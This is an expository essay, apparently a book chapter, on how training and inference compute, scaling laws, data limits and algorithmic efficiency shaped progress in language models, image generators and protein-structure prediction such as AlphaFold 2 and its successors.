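Their results for English-to-German translation show the saving. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent system (several networks combined) | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
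| Best convolutional system (several networks combined) | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The small transformer trained in 12 hours on eight chips and beat the convolutional system with about 1/23 of the training computation. The computation reported for the large transformer is about three times Epoch AI's estimate. The disadvantage of transformers is that attention compares all pairs of tokens, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

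### Counting the operations

The rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens suits the transformer because nearly all its parameters sit in matrices that process every token. Their number is about 12 × layers × width², where the width is how many numbers represent each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the total is

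6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations for training GPT-3. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that much computation would cost about $600,000. Training Grok 4 took roughly 1,600 times as much computation.

The rule works well for short texts but badly undercounts operations for very long ones, because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens. These add about 2 × layers × text length × width operations per token to a forward pass. For GPT-3, which handles 2,048 tokens at a time, that is 4.8 billion operations on top of the 350 billion that the rule counts (2 per parameter), or 1.4 percent. If the same network handled 128,000 tokens, the comparisons would take about 300 billion operations per token, nearly as many as everything else.

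### Kaplan's law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed three simple formulas, each of which holds when the other quantities are plentiful:

- for *N* parameters, loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
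- for *D* tokens, loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- for training compute *C*, loss is proportional to 1 / C^0.050

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5 percent, and using ten times as much compute lowers it by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The improvement is slow, but the trend for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Researchers might have put a lot of work into choosing the shape of these networks, but it affected the loss less than doubling the number of parameters did.

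Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and training data. They recommended increasing the number of parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of tokens in proportion to only C^0.27, even though loss falls with a larger exponent for data than for parameters, so doubling the data lowers it more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Training a very large model and stopping long before it has finished improving is therefore a better use of compute.

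Developers followed this advice. They trained GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher, which had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that all these models were too big for their compute budgets. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In their clearest experiment, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest loss, because smaller models had too few parameters to make good use of all the text and larger ones used up the budget after training on too little of it. The best size grew in proportion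 to C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

According to Kaplan's law, the best use of a hundred times the compute is to train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing model size and the amount of text about tenfold each.

In their third method they fitted one formula to all the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

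E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters and the third is the penalty for limited training text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this comes to

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99.

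Nearly all of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text. The team therefore trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test and needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a standard rule of thumb. By that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

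Hoffmann and colleagues thought the two laws differed because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, with the rate nearing zero only at the end. Measuring the loss partway through such a run makes short training look less effective than it is. Later work found other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the gap to Kaplan's small models and to leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. In one of Kaplan's smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, the omitted parameters outnumbered the counted ones 16 to 1. In a network the size of GPT-3, they are under half a percent of the total. Between these two networks, the counted parameters grow about 445,000-fold but the true total grows only about 26,000-fold, so Kaplan's method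 makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds that Kaplan's team did not count the final layer's computation, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and did not tune the training settings for each model size. Both papers reproduced the Chinchilla exponent without lowering the learning rate during training, so the cause Hoffmann proposed was probably not the main one.

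The Chinchilla paper also had errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the paper's data and found that the margins of error for the fitted formula were far too narrow, since margins that small would have required over 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit still supports roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves noted that they had only two large runs to compare, Gopher and Chinchilla.

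### What a lower loss predicts

A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. Chinchilla's loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles was about 4 percent lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0. Chinchilla's score was higher than forecasters had expected any model to reach by June 2023. The exam is the better comparison because some of Chinchilla's lower loss may come from Wikipedia test passages in its larger training set.

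Chinchilla had a higher average than Gopher but did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its writing was also about as toxic as Gopher's, since predicting text more accurately includes predicting offensive text.

Scores on a particular task can also jump while the loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and scores rose sharply in larger ones. These jumps come partly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 80 percent of the time passes 11 percent of such questions, and one that gets each right 95 percent of the time passes 60 percent. Researchers could have predicted the steady gain per digit from the loss law, but to predict when the score would jump,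 they would also have needed to know how many digits the task requires.

General models also took time to overtake specialized ones. In 2022 Chinchilla scored 80.8 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the best model trained on examples from the test scored 93.9 percent. This fits the crossover account, in which a general method trails until it has enough computation. However, the specialized models were also neural networks, so the comparison does not involve hand-written rules.

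### Images and video

A model can generate an image one pixel at a time, just as language models generate text one token at a time. ImageGPT did this. Attention compares each pixel with all the earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows quickly with image size. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has 256 times as many pixels as one of 64 × 64 and needs about 65,000 times as many comparisons.

Most image generators use diffusion instead. During training, a program mixes a picture with random noise:

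noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise,

where *a* runs from nearly 1, almost all picture, to nearly 0, almost all noise. The network sees the noisy picture, the amount of noise and usually a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times. Each repetition is a full run of the network, so the number of steps sets the inference compute.

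Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, measured how image quality varied with computation. They trained transformers of several sizes on ImageNet for 400,000 steps and scored them by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

| Network | Compute per run of the network (smallest = 1) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 68.4 |
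| Base | 3.8 | 43.5 |
| Large | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Extra large | 19.6 | 19.5 |

These networks all divide the picture into equally small patches. A base network with larger, and therefore fewer, patches needed about as much compute as the small network in the table. It scored almost exactly the same, 68.4, despite having four times as many parameters, so compute predicted quality better than parameter count did. Extra steps at inference could not make up for a weaker network. The large network with 1,000 steps produced worse pictures than the extra-large one with 128, despite using five times the compute.

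A video has many frames, so developers usually compress it and divide it into patches that span space and time. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) showed the same clips from its Sora model at three levels of training compute. The clips looked better at 4 times the base level and much better at 32 times, but OpenAI gave no scores.

People can now barely distinguish the best generated pictures from photographs. In a December 2026 study, Epoch AI found that US adults correctly identified 71 percent of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54 percent of those from models released since 2025. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so this test can measure little further improvement. The study also doesn't separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods.

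### Spending computation on reasoning

A language model that writes out intermediate steps does more computation before it answers, and each step can build on the last. Developers train models to write useful steps through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this type. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12 percent of the problems. OpenAI reported these results for o1:

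| Attempts per problem | How OpenAI chose the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 74% |
| 64 | The most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | A learned scoring program | 93% |

Using a thousand times as much inference compute added 19 points, or about 6 for each tenfold increase, though part of that gain may have come from the better method of choosing an answer. OpenAI also published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both in reinforcement learning and at inference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed the effect of training more clearly. Its R1-Zero model rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on the same exam through reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate.

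It is much less certain how reinforcement learning compares with longer reasoning as a use of computation. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That would be a much worse trade-off than the nearly even one Jones found in Hex. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI objected that Ord relied mainly on OpenAI's o1 charts, which had no numbers on the compute axis.

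Progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the best score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best and above the trend for reasoning models. Training compute also grew throughout this period, so reasoning doesn't account for all of the improvement, but the slower rise of the other models suggests that reasoning contributed a lot.

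### Why long tasks need more than arithmetic

Reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with tools, make sequential computation a problem again, as it was in training before the transformer. A model can read its input all at once, but it has to write its output one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token.

Sevilla analyzed Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model in about 0.87 milliseconds. That is slow for a single token but efficient if one reading serves hundreds of users. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, arithmetic rather than memory limits the rack's speed only once about 870 people share it.

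Serving each user also takes memory for the keys and values of the conversation so far. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of this data to slower storage. Sevilla estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000.

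FLOP/s alone are therefore a poor measure of capacity for this work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Li applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found in November 2026 that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. The newer chips evidently improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. Even the 4.6-fold growth is well below the growth in demand for tokens, which Sevilla estimated at roughly tenfold a year.

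### Whether text runs out first

The Chinchilla law makes text as important as computation, which raises the objection that text, rather than computation, will limit language models. Epoch AI has estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public text are good enough for training, and that developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032 (both figures are summarized by Longterm Wiki).

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run that uses C FLOP of compute needs √(20 × C / 6) tokens. A run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 41 trillion tokens if all its compute went into learning from text. The whole 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run 54 times as large. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size around the start of 2028.

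Developers can run short of text sooner because they often train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, to make the models cheaper to run. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time, or 50 times the Chinchilla ratio. A training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would need about 290 trillion tokens at Beam's ratio, nearly the entire supply. Developers who lack that much text can train a larger model on less, so scarcity would make models more expensive to run well before it stopped them improving.

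Reusing text helps to a limited extent. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that the benefit of repetition is largely gone after about sixteen passes. Epoch AI's estimate already allows for some repetition.

The other option is to have models write training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that when each model in a series was trained mainly on the previous model's output, the models gradually lost the rarer features of human writing and then degenerated. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding the generated text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, avoided this. That makes synthetic text safe to use, but doesn't guarantee that a model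 learns anything new from it.

Generated data can teach a model something new when a program can check the result. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of its own games because the rules of Go determine the winner, and R1-Zero could learn mathematics from its own attempts because the answers were known. In such subjects, developers can turn computation directly into training data, so a shortage of human text matters much less. No program can check a legal argument or a short story in this way, so people still have to decide which generated examples are good, as Khurram Javed pointed out.

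## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape takes months or years of laboratory work. By 2021, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while databases held billions of sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17 percent of the amino acids (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). A program that could work out the shape from the sequence would fill most of that gap.

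### How CASP scores predictions

Since 1994, researchers have compared their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organizers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not published, or are about to solve. Groups typically have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Some of the proteins have relatives with known structures that can serve as templates, but the hardest proteins to predict have no templates.

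The main score, GDT_TS, compares the predicted position of each amino acid with the measured one. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

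From the mid-1990s until 2016 accuracy improved slowly, and difficult proteins remained out of reach, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* recounts.

### Simulating the physics

A protein folds because its atoms push and pull on each other and on the water around them. In principle, a program can calculate these forces, move every atom a tiny distance and repeat until the chain settles into its shape. Each step can cover only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). At 2.5 femtoseconds a step, following a protein for one millisecond takes

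10⁻³ / (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 4 × 10¹¹ steps,

and each step needs the result of the one before.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a supercomputer called Anton specifically to simulate proteins. Its chips calculate forces between atoms so quickly that in 2010 a single simulation covered a millisecond of a protein's motion. A year later the laboratory reported that twelve small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids, had repeatedly folded in simulations into shapes close to the measured ones. Folding@home, which began at Stanford in 2000, uses spare capacity on volunteers' computers to run thousands of short simulations at once, then combines the results statistically. In 2020, when a surge of volunteers joined its coronavirus research, the network passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, faster than any supercomputer of the time.

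These projects showed that simulation can fold small, fast-folding proteins, but it never became a practical way to predict structures in general. Jumper and colleagues list three obstacles, of which more computation removes only the first: simulation requires too many operations, the formulas for the forces are not accurate enough, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, which the sequence does not describe.

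In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested whether standard energy calculations could pick the better of two predictions an AI agent had made for the same protein. The calculations did barely better than guessing, which suggests they are still a weak guide to the quality of a prediction.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in CASP13 in 2018. It used a convolutional network, the same type of network as AlexNet, and had a summed score of 52.8 in the hardest category, compared with 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind replaced it with a completely different system, AlphaFold 2.

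AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related sequences from other organisms and lining them up. If a large amino acid touches a small one in the folded protein, a mutation that enlarges the small one may ruin the fit unless another mutation shrinks the large one. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together, so correlated changes are a clue that two amino acids lie close together.

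The network then works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how they might be placed relative to each other. The tables pass through 48 blocks of calculations, each of which uses attention to update both and carry information between them.

The updates to the pair table use the fact that the distances between any three amino acids constrain one another. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 9 apart. The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. It still has to learn how to use those sides, but the design directs it to combinations that matter. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the pair table has 90,000 entries, each with 300 possible third corners, so each update involves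 27 million combinations.

Finally, the structure module uses the tables to build the protein's shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and rotate independently, and starts with all the pieces at the same point. Over several rounds it moves and rotates them into place, then adds the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. It produces the same shape regardless of the protein's orientation. The whole network then runs again with its output as an extra input, which noticeably improves accuracy.

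A conventional physics program cleans up the result by removing impossible bond lengths and overlaps, but this doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

At CASP14, AlphaFold 2's predictions had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, measured over the best-fitting 95 percent of each protein. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports summed ranking scores of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

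### A small training run

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores for about a week, followed by four more days of fine-tuning on larger pieces of protein. A TPU v3 chip has two cores and a peak speed of about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at full speed the 64 chips would have performed

64 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 11 × 86,400 ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Assuming the usual 30 to 50 percent utilization, the run took 2.2 × 10²¹ to 3.7 × 10²¹ floating-point operations. That much computation would cost $4,000 to $7,000 on H100s at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

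GPT-3, trained the same year, took roughly a hundred times as much computation as AlphaFold 2. This comparison somewhat understates the computation used for AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind trained a preliminary model and then five final ones. But even six complete runs would have taken about a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's computation. CSET was right that this breakthrough did not need record-breaking computing power.

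At its 2020 speed, Folding@home, which simulates protein physics on volunteers' computers, would have needed about an hour to perform as many operations as one AlphaFold 2 training run. Those computers could not have trained the network, because home internet connections are far too slow, but a shortage of operations clearly does not explain why simulation fell behind.

Training AlphaFold 2 would nevertheless have been out of reach for most researchers of earlier decades. The two chips that trained AlexNet in 2012 would have needed about a century. The supercomputer Roadrunner, which passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, could have performed the operations in four to six weeks, but the method was not yet known and access to the machine was restricted.

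### The data behind it

Researchers in 2008 also had less data to train on. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. If each of the roughly 100,000 different protein structures known by 2021 took one person six months to determine, the experiments took about 50,000 person-years. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits AlphaFold's success partly to decades of this experimental work.

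The related sequences came from another public effort. One of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches contains 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from organisms in soil and seawater that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 helped only a little. Leaving out either of two large collections of environmental sequences lowered accuracy by less than one GDT point on average, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1.

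DeepMind also used computation to supplement the experimental data. The preliminary model predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and DeepMind kept the high-confidence predictions. These made up three-quarters of the examples used to train the final models. To make the predictions harder to reproduce, DeepMind gave the new models fewer related sequences and only parts of each protein. Training on the predictions considerably improved accuracy, although the network could already reach high accuracy from experimental structures alone.

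From the first AlphaFold to the second, DeepMind mostly built in more geometry, whereas it had improved its programs between AlphaGo and AlphaZero by removing human knowledge. Jumper and colleagues say the added geometry helped the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known structures. They also removed parts of the design one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy.

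However, the new design removed some handwork. Earlier systems predicted distances and then used a hand-crafted procedure to assemble the shape, whereas AlphaFold 2 learned every step from the sequence to the positions of the atoms. It also learned to form hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold much of a protein together, without a formula for scoring them.

### Removing the built-in knowledge

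Later systems tested which parts of AlphaFold 2 were necessary. ESMFold, which Meta researchers introduced in 2022, omitted the search for related sequences. It relied instead on a protein language model, which learns to fill in missing amino acids much as a text model learns to predict words. A network that does this well has to learn which positions vary together, so much of the evolutionary information ends up in its parameters. ESMFold kept the pair table and its triangle updates.

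ESM3 moved further from a dedicated folding program. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained to generate new working proteins, and structure prediction is only one of its uses. AlphaFold 3, also from 2024, extended structure prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It generates atom positions by diffusion, as many image generators do, but still uses a pair table and triangle updates.

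SimpleFold, from Apple, removed nearly all of the specialized design. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, used standard transformer blocks with no pair table, triangle updates or related sequences. They did not build in the fact that turning a protein leaves its shape unchanged. Instead, they rotated the training examples at random and let the network learn it. They also compared SimpleFold with earlier systems on 70 proteins from CASP14 and on 183 generally easier ones from a test called CAMEO22:

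| System | Mean GDT_TS, CAMEO22 | Mean GDT_TS, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| ESMFold | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| ESM3 | 69.4 | 45.9 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 74.6 | 51.3 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 80.2 | 63.9 |

The largest SimpleFold scored nearly 13 points higher than the smallest on the harder test, the kind of improvement with scale that a general method should show. It also beat ESMFold on that test but remained more than 14 points behind AlphaFold 2. Going from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters added less than a point, even though the larger model also had over four times as much training data.

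SimpleFold also relies on more specialized knowledge than its design suggests. It represents each sequence with ESM-2, a 3-billion-parameter language model that Meta had already trained on proteins. Only about 160,000 of its 8.7 million training structures came from experiments, and the rest were predictions, mainly by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. SimpleFold could therefore learn triangle constraints from the predictions of models that had them built in, much as Stockfish's small network learned from Leela's evaluations.

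Like some earlier researchers, Wang and colleagues used physical simulations as training data. They trained a version of SimpleFold on simulated protein movements so that it could generate the several shapes a flexible protein takes instead of just one.

### The results of 2026

The strongest evidence that scale helps is ESMFold2, which the research institute Biohub released in May 2026. Its underlying language model has 6 billion parameters and took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to the model description *ESMC 6B*. That is about three-quarters of the compute used to train GPT-3 and roughly 60 to 110 times the compute used in one AlphaFold 2 training run. Latent Space, an AI newsletter and podcast, describes the language model as a "vanilla" transformer.

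The language model trained on 2.8 billion sequences. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, its training compute corresponds to about 6.6 trillion amino acids, or 2,400 per sequence. Since most proteins are a few hundred amino acids long, the model must have gone through the collection several times. Sequences are far more plentiful than structures, but at this scale their supply is also limited.

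Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 predicted 50 percent of antibody–antigen complexes acceptably from single sequences, while AlphaFold 3 predicted 47 percent using related sequences. These complexes are important in drug design. The lead is small, and Biohub's *ESMFold2* reports that the model still accepts related sequences as an optional input because they improve accuracy on difficult proteins. It also notes that the model's best predictions take more inference compute and that its training data included AlphaFold's predictions.

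Biohub used the system to predict 1.1 billion structures. Outside scientists interviewed for *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger wanted to know how well the system handles proteins very different from those already known, where the first ESMFold had been weak. Sergey Ovchinnikov pointed out that Biohub had not compared it directly with some other strong open models.

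Specialized systems also did well at CASP17, which ended in Rome in November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing center in Tianjin came first in predicting the structures of single proteins. The team's system gathers extra evolutionary data, then uses computation to run several specialized prediction programs in parallel and select the best of their candidates.

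General-purpose AI models have also begun to compete. In Zheng's test, agents tried to predict structures from CASP16 without using any other neural network. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without it. With databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with good templates but scored less than half as high as it did on those with none.

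Some of these abilities come from training on proteins. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the proteins were shuffled, and it beat every open protein language model tested. Models from OpenAI and Google showed almost none of this ability. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes GPT-6 models designing proteins through reasoning and code, with laboratory evidence of binding to five targets. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that folding by general models depends on remembered data. If so, the supply of data becomes more important, but this doesn't count against general methods, since AlphaFold also learned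 from data.

### What built-in knowledge saved

Protein folding supports the claim that learning gains from computation, but it qualifies the thesis's explanation of why hand-built knowledge succeeds. Built-in knowledge reduced the number of operations in the games and vision programs, whereas AlphaFold 2's triangle updates increased it. Without the averaging over repeated runs that DeepMind used at CASP14, AlphaFold 2 takes 0.6 minutes on a V100 to predict the structure of a protein of 256 amino acids and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500, about 200 times as long for ten times the length. But the geometry built into the updates helped the network learn from far fewer experimental structures than it would otherwise have needed, which mattered because data were a tighter limit than computation.

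Later developers could remove much of the geometry built into AlphaFold 2 because running the model had by then produced millions of additional structures for training. These predicted structures contain AlphaFold 2's errors, so they cannot fully replace experiments on unfamiliar proteins.

The form of the knowledge also matters. In *AgentFold* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested about 80 variants of a small folding network based on ESMFold. Reliable improvements tended to come from hints that training could adjust or override, while direct changes to the geometry often made training unstable.

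## How much of the progress came from computation and how much from algorithms

AlphaFold 2 took only a few thousand dollars' worth of computation to train, and a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer. Good algorithms can therefore make up for a lack of computation, but these examples don't measure how much algorithms and computation each contributed to AI's progress overall. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation newer methods need to reach the same performance.

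### Matching AlexNet with fewer operations

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. They retrained well-known networks from 2012 to 2019 and counted the training operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which they set at having the correct label among five guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet pictures. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached that accuracy with 1/44 of AlexNet's computation. It needed 1/22 as many passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations. The computation required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

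The measured gain from algorithms depends on small choices, such as when training stops. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The level of performance can matter much more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the computation needed to get 60 percent of ImageNet pictures right on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent, close to the record at the time, it estimated a halving time of less than one month. Progress also varied between tasks. In translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 1/61 of the computation.

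This method misses the progress that makes a new ability possible. Nobody had matched AlexNet's accuracy before 2012, so the ideas behind AlexNet add nothing to the factor of 44. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an earlier Atari-playing program, scaled up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation. They therefore think their figure is too low.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" combines its result with OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Algorithms had become 25 times as efficient by 2018, and multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about a fifth of that growth.

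### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a statistical approach. They collected the sizes, training data and test results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and tokens become more useful every year. A model with N parameters from year Y counts as having

effective parameters = N × e^(a × (Y − Y₀)),

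where Y₀ is a base year and *a* is the yearly rate of improvement. Tokens have a similar formula with their own rate. In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, or anywhere from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while the computation used in training grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, computation thus accounts for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of the changes. By this method, 60 to 95 percent of the improvement came from larger models and more data, both of which take more computation.

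The share of progress due to algorithms fell over time. Algorithms accounted for about 41 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only 7 percent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the main reason is that spending on computation rose sharply, since they found no sign that algorithms were improving more slowly. They also warn that no pair of models in their data shows a saving in computation anywhere near 22,000-fold.

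*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute. It finds that technical progress matters most below the frontier, where it lets developers reproduce existing abilities with cheaper models.

### Chess, weather and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked at fields with longer histories. They compared performance with the logarithm of computing power and concluded that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. The last column below gives results from a stricter test comparing changes in performance with changes in computing power.

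| Field | Gain for each tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained | Variation in changes explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
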